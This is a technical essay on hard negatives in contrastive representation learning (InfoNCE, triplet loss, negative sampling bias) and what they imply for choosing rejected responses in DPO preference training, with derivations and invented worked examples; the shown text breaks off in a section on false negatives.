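# Hard negatives in contrastive representation learning and what they teach about preference optimization

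## Contrastive losses, hard negatives and preference pairs

Contrastive representation learning is a family of methods for training neural networks by comparison. The network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Training moves the embeddings of matching inputs together and pushes those of non-matching inputs apart. Engineers use the resulting vectors for face recognition, image classification and search. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses comparisons, but to train a language model. It takes a prompt with two responses, a chosen one that a person or another model preferred and a rejected one, and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

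Contrastive learning and preference optimization both require someone to supply wrong answers. Researchers in contrastive learning call these negatives, and for more than a decade they have studied how hard (roughly, how easy to confuse with the right answer) they should be. Anyone who assembles preference pairs faces a similar choice over rejected responses. This choice still matters in practice because developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training language models from feedback, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among recent models whose makers used it, alone or in a mixture, though he thinks it leads to a good model rather than the best one.

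### Anchors, positives and negatives

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduces SimCLR, a system that learns from images without labels. SimCLR crops each photograph at random twice, distorts the colours and blurs the results, which gives two different views of the same photograph. One view is the anchor, which training compares with the other items, and the other is the positive, which should match the anchor. Views of all the other photographs in the batch (the group of examples that the network processes in one training step) are the negatives, which training treats as non-matches.

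In search, the anchor is a query. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A good positive is a sentence about Sala Baker, the actor who played the villain Sauron. The question and the sentence both contain the title of the films, but the system has to learn that "bad guy" and "villain" have similar meanings. It embeds questions with one network and passages with another, and scores a match by the dot product of the two vectors. It can draw negatives from some 21 million Wikipedia passages, but nearly all of them are useless for this question. The system would learn almost nothing from a passage on crop rotation. It would learn more from a passage on how the film crew built the sets, which shares words with the question but doesn't answer it.

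The passage about the sets is a hard negative, which is a negative that the current model scores close to or above the positive. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) says that a useful negative should truly be a non-match and that the current embedding should place it near the anchor. These conditions conflict because the items nearest the anchor are also the most likely to be false negatives, meaning items that actually match it. The second condition also makes hardness depend on the current model as well as the item, so a passage that is hard at the start of training may be trivial later.

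### The triplet loss and InfoNCE

The triplet loss uses one anchor, one positive and one negative at a time. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition network with it. The anchor and positive are two pictures of one person, and the negative is a picture of somebody else:

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive)² − d(anchor, negative)² + α)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and α is a margin, which FaceNet sets to 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin. FaceNet's embeddings all have length one, so a squared distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the dot product, or similarity. A negative therefore produces a gradient only if its similarity to the anchor is higher than the positive's or less than 0.1 below it, and triplets with easier negatives take computing time without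 changing the model.

Schroff and his co-authors therefore had to search for useful triplets. Searching the whole training set for the hardest negative was infeasible, and they expected that it would turn up mostly mislabelled and badly photographed faces. They searched inside large batches instead, usually of about 1,800 faces. They also favoured "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther from the anchor than the positive does but still inside the margin. The hardest negatives could make the model collapse early in training and map every face to the same point.

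InfoNCE, now the standard contrastive loss, compares the positive with many negatives at once. It comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which frames the task as classification: given a set that contains one positive and several negatives, pick out the positive. Write s₊ for the similarity of anchor and positive, and sⱼ for the similarity of anchor and negative number j. Then

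loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) ]

The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature τ divides every similarity before the softmax. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) shows that, with a single negative, the contrastive loss is equivalent to a triplet loss whose margin is proportional to the temperature.

### Where the negatives come from

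Taking negatives from the rest of the batch requires the least computation. SimCLR uses both views of every other image, so a batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. Karpukhin's group does the same with text. In a batch of 128 questions, each question's negatives are the passages that answer the other 127, which adds almost no computation because the network has already embedded them.

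A memory queue can supply more negatives than the batch contains. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, keep the embeddings of recent batches in a queue and compare each new anchor with all of them. Because older entries come from an older version of the network, they use a second encoder for the queue that changes slowly, so that neighbouring entries stay comparable. At each step, its parameters become a weighted average of their previous values (99.9%) and those of the network in training (0.1%). An alternative that stores one embedding for every image in the dataset scored 2.6 points lower on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, which they attribute to stale entries.

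Batches and queues supply many negatives but include hard ones only by chance, whereas mining searches for hard ones deliberately. Karpukhin and colleagues run each question through BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by shared keywords, and keep a top-ranked passage that lacks the answer. Their best model adds one such passage per question to the in-batch negatives. BM25 never changes, though, so its list reflects the errors of keyword search rather than those of the network. ANCE, a baseline in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (2021), mines with the network itself. Every 10,000 training steps, it embeds the whole corpus again and builds a new list.

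### How InfoNCE weights its negatives

Even without mining, InfoNCE concentrates on hard negatives, and its gradient shows why. Split the logarithm first:

loss = −s₊/τ + log( exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

Now differentiate with respect to the similarity of one negative. The first term does not contain sⱼ, and the second gives

∂loss/∂sⱼ = (1/τ) · Pⱼ, where Pⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) )

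So the push on each negative is proportional to its softmax probability, the probability that the model would pick it as the match. The derivative for the positive is −(1/τ)(1 − P₊). Since the probabilities add up to one, 1 − P₊ is the sum of the negatives' probabilities, so the pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives, as Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*.

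Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 and three negatives have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. Their weights depend heavily on the temperature:

| Negative's similarity | Weight at τ = 0.1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 0.0 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.27 | 0.58 |

At temperature 0.1, the hardest negative receives 98% of the total push, about 1,100 times as much as the easiest. At temperature 0.5, it receives 59%, four times as much as the easiest. The gradient also carries the factor 1/τ, so the push on the hardest negative is about 2.7 at the lower temperature and 0.7 at the higher one, although the table's first row might suggest the reverse. The negatives with similarities 0.3 and 0.0 would contribute nothing to FaceNet's triplet loss, and the one at 0.7 is exactly at its threshold.

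*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) splits these weights into two factors. The first is their total, 1 − P₊, which sets how strongly this anchor updates the network. The second is each negative's share of that total. In the example at τ = 0.1, the total is 0.27 and the shares are 98%, 2% and 0.1%. DPO has a counterpart to the total but not to the shares, because each pair contains only one rejected response.

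Wang and Liu also show that as the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and InfoNCE becomes a triplet loss with no margin. As the temperature grows without limit, all negatives get equal weight. In their experiments, the model learned nothing useful with the zero-temperature loss. The equal-weight loss performed well below ordinary InfoNCE but became competitive once they explicitly restricted it to the hardest negatives, which is good evidence that it had lacked InfoNCE's concentration on hard negatives.

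The SimCLR experiments support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Chen and colleagues compared InfoNCE with a margin loss and a logistic loss, neither of which weights negatives by their relative hardness. Accuracy on ImageNet was 63.9% for InfoNCE, 50.9% for the margin loss and 51.6% for the logistic loss. Semi-hard mining raised the latter two to 57.5% and 57.9%, closing about half the gap to InfoNCE. Wang and Liu had closed nearly all of it, but they used a different loss and a different rule for picking negatives, so it is hard to say how much of InfoNCE's advantage the weighting explains.

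### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response and a rejected response. The usual statistical account of such data is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 is

exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. This is already a softmax over two candidates. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then trained the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps.

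Their starting point is the usual goal of that reinforcement learning: earn a high reward without straying too far from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training. A number β sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

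r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. Let u be the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, which is the chosen response's lead. Then

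DPO loss = −log σ(u)

The DPO loss has the same form as InfoNCE with a single negative, which simplifies to −log σ((s₊ − s₋)/τ), with β in place of 1/τ. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives an InfoNCE-type loss for any number of scored responses and recovers DPO as the special case of two responses with a strict winner. The default of Rafailov and colleagues, β = 0.1, therefore corresponds to a temperature of 10, though on a quite different scale, since cosine similarities stay between −1 and 1 while the log ratio of a long response can reach the tens.

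### One half for every pair

The gradient takes two steps. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The derivative of u with respect to the model's parameters is β times the difference between two gradients, and the reference model drops out because it is frozen. Together:

∇loss = −β · σ(−u) · [ ∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x) ]

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−u) is the pair weight, which Lambert labels "how wrong". It approaches 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and 0 when the reverse is true. (An appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two responses inside the sigmoid; the main text is correct.) The weight shrinks as the model learns a pair, which makes further updates from that pair smaller. Rafailov's group found that the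 model could degenerate without this weight.

The DPO weight for a preference pair has the same formula as the InfoNCE weight for one negative, σ((s₋ − s₊)/τ), but the scores are implicit rewards instead of similarities. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every probability ratio between them is one and every implicit reward is zero. Every pair in the dataset therefore has weight σ(0) = 0.5.

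InfoNCE gives harder negatives more weight from the first step. With the positive again at similarity 0.8, τ = 0.1 and one negative at a time, a negative at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.27, and one at 0.0 gets 0.0003. DPO would start both at 0.5. Even if the starting model assigns one rejected response a much higher probability than another, dividing by the reference model's probabilities removes that difference. Any emphasis on hard pairs at that stage therefore has to come from whoever built the dataset.

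Pairs with equal weights can still produce different updates, because the bracketed difference between gradients varies from pair to pair. If two responses open with the same words, those words contribute identical terms to both gradients, and the terms cancel. A pair that differs only in its last sentence therefore gives a gradient from that sentence alone.

As training goes on, the weights spread out. A lead of 1 reduces the weight to 0.27, a lead of 2 to 0.12 and a lead of 4 to 0.02, while a pair on which the rejected response leads by 2 has a weight of 0.88. At β = 0.1, a lead of 2 means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, since training began. Over responses of several hundred tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), this is a modest shift per token. At β = 0.5, which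 Rafailov's group used for summarization, the same lead requires a factor of about 55. DPO therefore comes to favour pairs that it has not yet learned, but how soon depends on β, and learning is always measured relative to the reference model.

### Four things called "hard"

In embedding work, "hard negative" can have a single meaning because, at least in search, the similarity used in the loss also ranks the results once the system is running. Preference training has no single measure like this. The language model generates text according to π, the DPO loss scores responses by π relative to π_ref, and a judge who may have nothing to do with either decides which response is better. Researchers call preference pairs hard for at least four different reasons.

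Some preference pairs have a small quality gap, meaning that a judge or reward model scores the two responses almost equally. DPO does not directly account for the size of the gap, because its loss uses only which response won. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem distinguishability and lists it among the main issues of data quality. Offset DPO, a variant in Lambert's lecture, requires the preferred response to lead by a larger margin when the preference is stronger. Small gaps also make labels unreliable. Under Bradley–Terry, a response whose true reward is higher by 0.2 wins only 55% of the time.

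A pair can also be hard because its responses are similar in wording or in hidden states, the vectors the network computes as it reads them. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows in simplified settings that the more tokens two responses share, the more their gradients point the same way. This matters for likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response's probability falls during training.

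The rejected response may instead have a high probability under the current model, which makes it a mistake the model would actually make. Such a response is probably the closest equivalent to a hard negative in search. The surest way to get these responses is to sample them from the model being trained, and responses sampled this way are called on-policy.

Lastly, the chosen response's implicit reward can be only slightly higher than the rejected response's, or even lower. Of the four, only this difference appears in DPO's pair weight, and at the first step it is the same for every pair.

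An invented case shows how far these can come apart. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and the chosen response is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Training is under way with β = 0.5, and the chosen response's log-probability has risen from −16 under the reference model to −14 now, an implicit reward of 1. Here are four candidates for the rejected response, with made-up numbers:

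| Rejected response | Quality gap (out of 10) | Wording | Log-probability, reference → now | Lead | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Boil it for two minutes, then cool it in cold water." | 7 | one word changed | −19 → −23 | 3 | 0.05 |
| "Ten minutes at a rolling boil does it; run it under the cold tap afterwards." | 0.5 | mostly different | −34 → −36 | 2 | 0.12 |
| "It depends how you like it." | 6 | different | −5 → −6 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
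| "Great question! Eggs are fun to cook." | 8 | different | −29 → −25 | −1 | 0.73 |

Each row is the hardest by exactly one measure. The two-minute egg has nearly the same wording as the chosen response, but it is a plainly bad answer that the model has already learned to avoid. The rolling boil is almost as good as the chosen response but looks nothing like it. Of the four, the model is most likely to write "It depends how you like it", even when log-probabilities are divided by length. The cheerful non-answer is improbable, but its probability has risen since training began, perhaps because other pairs in the dataset rewarded a friendly tone. DPO therefore gives it by far the largest weight.

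Experiments in which hard pairs helped have usually varied only one of these columns, so their results may not hold for the others. The third row shows how mixing up the columns can mislead. The model is still about 3,000 times likelier to write "It depends how you like it" than the chosen response, which would be a glaring error in a search engine. But DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.18, down from 0.5 at the start, because training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

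## Estimation theory: hard negatives as samples from the model's own errors

InfoNCE compares the positive with a limited set of negatives, but with unlimited computing power one would compare it with every candidate. For Karpukhin et al.'s search system, that would mean a softmax over all 21 million passages, whose denominator, the normalizing sum, adds up exp(s) for each of them. Ma and Collins (2018) explain in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that maximum-likelihood training requires this sum or its derivatives at every step. In search, this takes more than 21 million additions, because each update makes every stored embedding slightly out of date, and the embeddings would have to be recomputed. InfoNCE therefore uses a sample of negatives in place of the full sum, and one can ask which sample gives a gradient closest to the full one.

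### The bias formula

Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, answer this by computing the error. Take a query x with correct match y₁, and let the score s already include the temperature. The gradient of the full loss is

∇(full loss) = −∇s(x, y₁) + Σ_y p(y|x) ∇s(x, y)

where p(y|x) is the model's softmax probability and the sum runs over all candidates. The sampled loss has the same first term. In the second, the softmax covers only y₁ and the sampled negatives, so every other candidate has weight zero on that step. Let γ(y|x) be the average weight of candidate y over all the samples one might draw. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the first terms and leaves

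bias = E[ Σ_y ( p(y|x) − γ(y|x) ) ∇s(x, y) ]

The average weight γ(y|x) is also the probability of picking y if we draw the correct match and the negatives, then sample one item from this set by softmax. The bias is zero if this probability equals p(y|x).

Their second theorem gives a case in which it should. If the model is already correct and the negatives are drawn from the model's own distribution p, the bias is zero. The idea of the proof is that the correct match is then also a draw from p, so nothing distinguishes it from the negatives, and whichever item the lottery returns should be another draw from p.

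That claim is too strong, because the final pick depends on the model's scores. Suppose a query has two acceptable labels with true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the model has learned them exactly, and we draw one negative from it. The correct label and the negative are both the first label with probability 0.81. They are one of each with probability 0.18, and the softmax then picks the first label nine times in ten. So γ = 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.972, when it should be 0.9. A uniformly drawn negative gives exactly 0.9. The theorem does hold when every query has one certain answer, which is roughly the situation in search. Zhang and Stratos measured less bias with model-drawn negatives in an experiment where the labels were close to certain.

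A third theorem considers an opponent who chooses a fixed number of negatives to maximize the loss. Because the loss rises with every negative's score, the opponent picks the highest-scoring wrong candidates. Mining negatives from the top of a retrieval list is therefore training against the worst case. The second theorem supports the slightly different practice of sampling negatives from the model, which sometimes returns easy ones. The third theorem also assumes that every candidate other than y₁ is wrong.

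### A corpus of four passages

Keep the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* and shrink the corpus to four passages. The model gives probability 0.5 to the correct one, about Sala Baker, 0.4 to the one about the film sets, and 0.05 each to passages on crop rotation and tax law. Each training step uses one wrong passage. These are the average weights under three ways of picking it:

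| Passage | Full softmax | Uniform draw | Draw from the model | Always the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sala Baker (correct) | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Film sets | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Crop rotation | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Tax law | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Size of the bias | 0 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Uniform sampling, for instance, draws the film-sets passage a third of the time. When drawn, the passage has a softmax weight of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, against the correct passage, so its average weight is a third of that, or 0.15. The last row is the length of the vector of differences from the full softmax.

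Uniform draws mostly return easy passages, on which the model looks nearly perfect. The pull on the correct passage, one minus its weight, is then only 0.21 when it should be 0.5. Drawing from the model raises the pull to 0.37, but the crop-rotation passage then gets a weight of 0.009, less than a fifth of what it should be. This happens because hardness is counted twice. The film-sets passage is eight times as likely to be drawn as the crop-rotation passage, and it also gets about five times the weight when drawn.

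Hard negatives have an advantage here only if the model's errors are concentrated. If the three wrong passages had probabilities of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 instead, the bias would be 0.29 for uniform draws, 0.29 for draws from the model and 0.31 for always taking the hardest passage. In a corpus of millions where nearly every passage is irrelevant to a given question, the model's errors are probably usually concentrated, at least once training is under way.

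### Correcting for how the negatives were drawn

In *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Kernel Based Sampling*, Blanc and Rendle (2017) correct this double counting in models that choose among many classes, such as the words of a vocabulary. For each sampled negative, they divide exp(s) by m·q, where m is the number of negatives and q is the probability of drawing that one, so that rare draws count for more. They prove that the gradient is then unbiased if and only if q is proportional to the model's own softmax probabilities, whether or not those probabilities are correct.

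The four passages show why. When the model samples from the wrong passages, it draws the one on film sets with probability 0.8, and the corrected term is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. For the passage on crop rotation, the term is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Every draw gives 0.5, which is the exact total for the three wrong passages, so the sampled denominator always equals the full one. The average weights are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, the correct values. Uniform draws with the same correction still have a bias of 0.20.

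Drawing exact samples from a softmax takes as much computation as the softmax itself, so Blanc and Rendle built a distribution that roughly follows it but is faster to sample from. They tested it on a language model with a 10,000-word vocabulary and on YouTube recommendations with up to 100,000 videos. It matched the full softmax with between a tenth and a hundredth as many samples as uniform sampling needed. Once the bias was gone, extra negatives usually did not make training converge faster. *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Inverted Multi-Index* (2025) still starts from the same trade-off, in which fewer negatives are needed as the sampling distribution gets closer to the target.

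InfoNCE as search engineers normally use it has no such correction. Ma and Collins analyse a ranking loss that is InfoNCE with log q subtracted from each score s. They prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, it recovers the true probabilities with any number of negatives, even one. Without the subtraction, their argument implies that exp(s) becomes proportional to the true probability divided by q. If q is the model's own distribution, exp(s) is then proportional to the square root of the true probability, so for the query whose labels have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the model learns 0.75 and 0.25. This is good enough for a search engine, which only uses the order of the results, but the distortion would matter for a language model, which generates text from its probabilities.

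### ANCE and the size of the gradient

*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong et al., 2020), which introduced ANCE, argues that hard negatives speed up training. It starts from a standard result on importance sampling. If training draws each of N negatives with some probability and scales its gradient by one over N times that probability, the average gradient stays the same. Progress per step is then fastest when the probabilities are proportional to the gradient sizes. A negative that the model already separates from the positive has a gradient near zero, so a step spent on it barely changes the model.

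They argue that random batches contain almost no negatives that could mislead the model. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of 21 million passages could mislead the model on each question, 127 randomly drawn passages would include one of them for about one question in 1,650.

Zhang and Stratos examine whether the average step points in the same direction as the full softmax gradient. The ANCE argument takes the direction as given and is about how quickly training converges. These two aims can conflict, because the scaling keeps the average correct only if every negative could be selected. ANCE draws only from the top of its list, so no scaling could recover the average over the corpus.

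Large gradients aren't always useful either. *SimANS* (2022) reports that, in a dense retrieval model, negatives ranked near the positive had relatively large average gradients with relatively small variance. High variance slows convergence, and top-ranked passages are often false negatives, so these measurements favour negatives ranked close to the positive over those at the very top of the list.

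In DPO, choosing rejected responses by gradient size would favour ones that look nothing like the chosen response and that the model would hardly ever write. Two of the four meanings of "hard" would class these as easy. At the first step all pairs have equal weight, so the size of an update depends only on the difference between the two responses' gradients. Shared wording shrinks this difference. Improbable text tends to enlarge it, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001.

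### Rejected responses as samples for a normalizer

The bias argument has a more direct counterpart in preference training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive the DPO loss as an approximation to maximum likelihood. Write h(y) for the implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Assume that chosen responses are draws from an ideal distribution π\*, and that some other distribution μ, called the proposal, supplies the rejected ones. Then model π\* by

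p(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(h(y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y μ(y|x) · exp(h(y))

The negative log-likelihood of a chosen response y₀ is −h(y₀) + log Z(x), plus a term in μ that training cannot change. Z(x) runs over every possible response, but because μ weights the terms, it is also the average of exp(h) over responses drawn from μ. A sample can estimate an average. Chen and colleagues draw M responses from μ, add the chosen one, and use

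Ẑ(x) = ( exp(h(y₀)) + exp(h(y₁)) + … + exp(h(y_M)) ) / (M + 1)

Putting Ẑ in place of Z and dropping the constant log(M + 1) gives

loss = −h(y₀) + log Σᵢ exp(h(yᵢ))

This is InfoNCE with implicit rewards as the similarities, and when M = 1 it is the DPO loss. The rejected response serves as a sample for estimating Z.

The exact gradient of log Z is the average of ∇h over responses drawn from p, so a sample from p would estimate it best. Because p gives extra probability to responses with a high implicit reward, Chen and colleagues conclude that rejected responses should be hard negatives in this sense, and their algorithm MC-PO selects them on this basis from a list of candidates. The 2026 conference version describes these as the rejected samples that the current policy (the model in training) has most difficulty telling apart.

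The formula gives rather weak support for sampling rejected responses from the current model. If the proposal is the reference model, p is proportional to π_ref^(1−β) · π^β, and at β = 0.1 the reference model dominates this blend. p equals the current model only at β = 1, where Z is the sum of the model's own probabilities. That sum is always one, so there is nothing to estimate, and the exact loss would be ordinary maximum likelihood on the chosen responses, with no term for rejected ones.

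Something similar happens at the first step for any β, when the trained and reference models are identical. The gradient of log π, averaged over the model's own responses, is zero, because probability gained by some responses has to come from others. A rejected response drawn at random from the reference model would therefore contribute only noise. Real rejected responses also contribute a consistent direction, because a judge preferred another response to each of them. The derivation leaves out the judge, so it doesn't account for this effect.

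Selecting for high implicit reward also repeats the double counting from the four passages, because the DPO weight already favours such responses.

Chen and colleagues prove an unbiasedness result about the chosen response, y₀. If y₀ is drawn from p, the gradient of log Ẑ equals the gradient of log Z on average. They offer this as an explanation of why online methods, which generate fresh responses during training, do better than offline ones. But when y₀ is drawn from p, the average of −∇h(y₀) cancels the gradient of log Z, so the expected gradient is zero and the model doesn't learn. Their online variant generates several responses and uses the best as y₀. This selection supplies the learning signal, but it means that y₀ is no longer a draw from p, as the theorem requires.

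### What an identical formula proves

Other groups have derived the DPO loss from contrastive learning in other ways. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) starts from mutual information, which here measures how much a response reveals about whether it was chosen, given the prompt. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on this quantity, and with the implicit reward as the score, the bound becomes the DPO objective. The derivation assumes that rejected responses come from the reference model.

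Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, instead use Donsker and Varadhan's bound on the mutual information between the trained model and an imagined model that writes chosen responses. They also arrive at DPO, but the last step is loose because the score they specify divides by a response's probability under the imagined model, while DPO divides by its probability under the reference model. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* obtains DPO as a special case of matching likelihood ratios, without a normalizing constant.

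So the same formula has several derivations, which give different accounts of what a rejected response is for. The identity doesn't show which derivation is right, but it does mean that any result that follows from the formula alone holds whatever the scores mean and wherever the pairs come from. The pair weight follows from the formula alone, but the bias theorem also requires a full sum worth approximating and a known way of drawing negatives.

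Calling the loss a mutual-information bound also doesn't explain much about how it behaves. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Both preference papers use the mutual-information framework to replace DPO. Xiao and colleagues switch to another bound and get a loss that pushes a rejected response down less as its probability falls. Lv and colleagues switch to an estimator based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because estimates of the Donsker–Varadhan type have high variance when there are few negatives. In their synthetic test with a single negative, the replacement had much lower gradient variance but was not consistently more accurate. If maximizing mutual information is compatible with all these losses, it cannot be the reason DPO treats hard pairs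 in the particular way it does.

### The ideal rejected response

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask directly where rejected responses should come from, and their answer need not be the hardest ones. It follows from a short calculation. Suppose chosen responses come from a distribution p_c and rejected ones, independently, from p_r. Given two responses a and b, one from each, the probability that a is the chosen one is

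p_c(a) p_r(b) / ( p_c(a) p_r(b) + p_c(b) p_r(a) ) = σ( log[ p_c(a)/p_r(a) ] − log[ p_c(b)/p_r(b) ] )

DPO fits σ(h(a) − h(b)) to the same probability. With enough data, then, (π/π_ref)^β becomes proportional to p_c/p_r. Won and colleagues assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, which is approximately true when developers have first fine-tuned it on them. They then require training to end at a target model π\*. Solving for the rejected distribution gives

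p_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_ref(y) / π\*(y) )^β

These are responses that the reference model would write, tilted towards those that the target model would write less often.

Take the boiled egg again, with three possible answers and invented probabilities:

| Answer | Reference model | Target model | Ideal rejected, β = 1 | Ideal rejected, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes (good) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
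| "It depends how you like it" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Two minutes (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

At β = 1, the evasive answer and the wrong answer gain in equal proportion, although the model is three times as likely to write the evasive one. The gain depends on how far the target lowers an answer's probability relative to the reference model, not on how common the answer is. At β = 0.1, the ideal distribution is nearly identical to the reference model's. Won and colleagues present their formula as an alternative to two conflicting recommendations, one to maximize the quality gap and the other to minimize differences.

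The formula gives odd results as a guide to collecting data. At β = 1, the good answer would be the rejected response in 36% of pairs, a rate no competent judge would produce. Applying the formula also requires knowing π\*, and a developer who had π\* would not need DPO. In a synthetic test with a small set of classes in place of responses, Won and colleagues constructed a target and the matching rejected distribution, and DPO came closer to the target than several rival losses. Since they built the data to satisfy the theorem, the test checks the algebra but is weak evidence about real preference data.

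### One negative, no corpus and no shared batch

SimCLR uses thousands of negatives for each positive pair, while a preference pair has one. Having only one is less damaging than it sounds. Ma and Collins's guarantee holds for a single negative if the scores are corrected, although the method uses data as efficiently as maximum likelihood only when the number of negatives grows large. Lv and colleagues also object that estimates of this type cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of negatives. If the positive is counted too, the limit for a pair is log 2, or one bit. This limit does no harm in Xiao's version, because whether a response was chosen is itself only one bit of information.

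The size of the response space is a more serious difference. Ma and Collins assume a finite set of candidates and a sampling distribution that gives each one a nonzero probability. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, but a preference dataset contains only a handful per prompt, so many models can fit the data equally well. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss may have several minimizers, only one of which has the required relation to the true reward. Similarly, *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) points out that comparing responses with each other leaves their absolute probabilities undetermined.

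A search engineer can rank the whole corpus to find the hardest negative, or close to it. Nobody can rank every possible response, and the one with the highest implicit reward might be useless anyway. A nonsense string whose probability had risen from 10⁻³⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁸⁰ would have an implicit reward of 4.6 at β = 0.1, yet the model would never write it. Sampling, however, is much easier with a language model, because each response it generates is a draw from its own distribution. An exact draw from a search engine's softmax requires a score for every passage.

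The easiest negatives to get in contrastive learning are the other examples in the batch, but these have almost no use in preference training. All queries in a search system share one corpus, so a passage that answers one question is a legitimate candidate for every other. In preference training, each prompt has its own normalizing sum, Z. A reply about the capital of Peru has practically no probability as an answer to a question about eggs, so it doesn't help us estimate Z for that question.

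It would also take a lot of compute. With a batch of 128 questions, a search model computes 256 embeddings, and the dot products between them add very little computation. A language model has to process each response together with each prompt, which takes 16,384 evaluations with the trained model and another 16,384 with the reference model.

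## False negatives and sampling bias in theory

The estimates so far assumed that every candidate except the labelled match is wrong, but with unlabelled data nobody has checked that this is true. If a SimCLR anchor shows a beagle, any other beagle in the batch counts as a negative. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so in a batch of 8,192 images, about 16 of the 16,382 negatives belong to the anchor's own class. Training pushes them away from the anchor like the rest.

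### Class collision

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, supplied the model on which most of the work below builds. It assumes that the data come from latent classes, categories that exist but that the training algorithm never sees. A positive pair is two independent draws from one class. For a negative, nature picks a class afresh and draws one item from it. Let ρ be the probability that this second class is the same as the first, which is 1/C if there are C equally common classes. The loss then splits in two:

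loss = (1 − ρ) · (loss when the negative comes from another class) + ρ · (loss when it comes from the same class)

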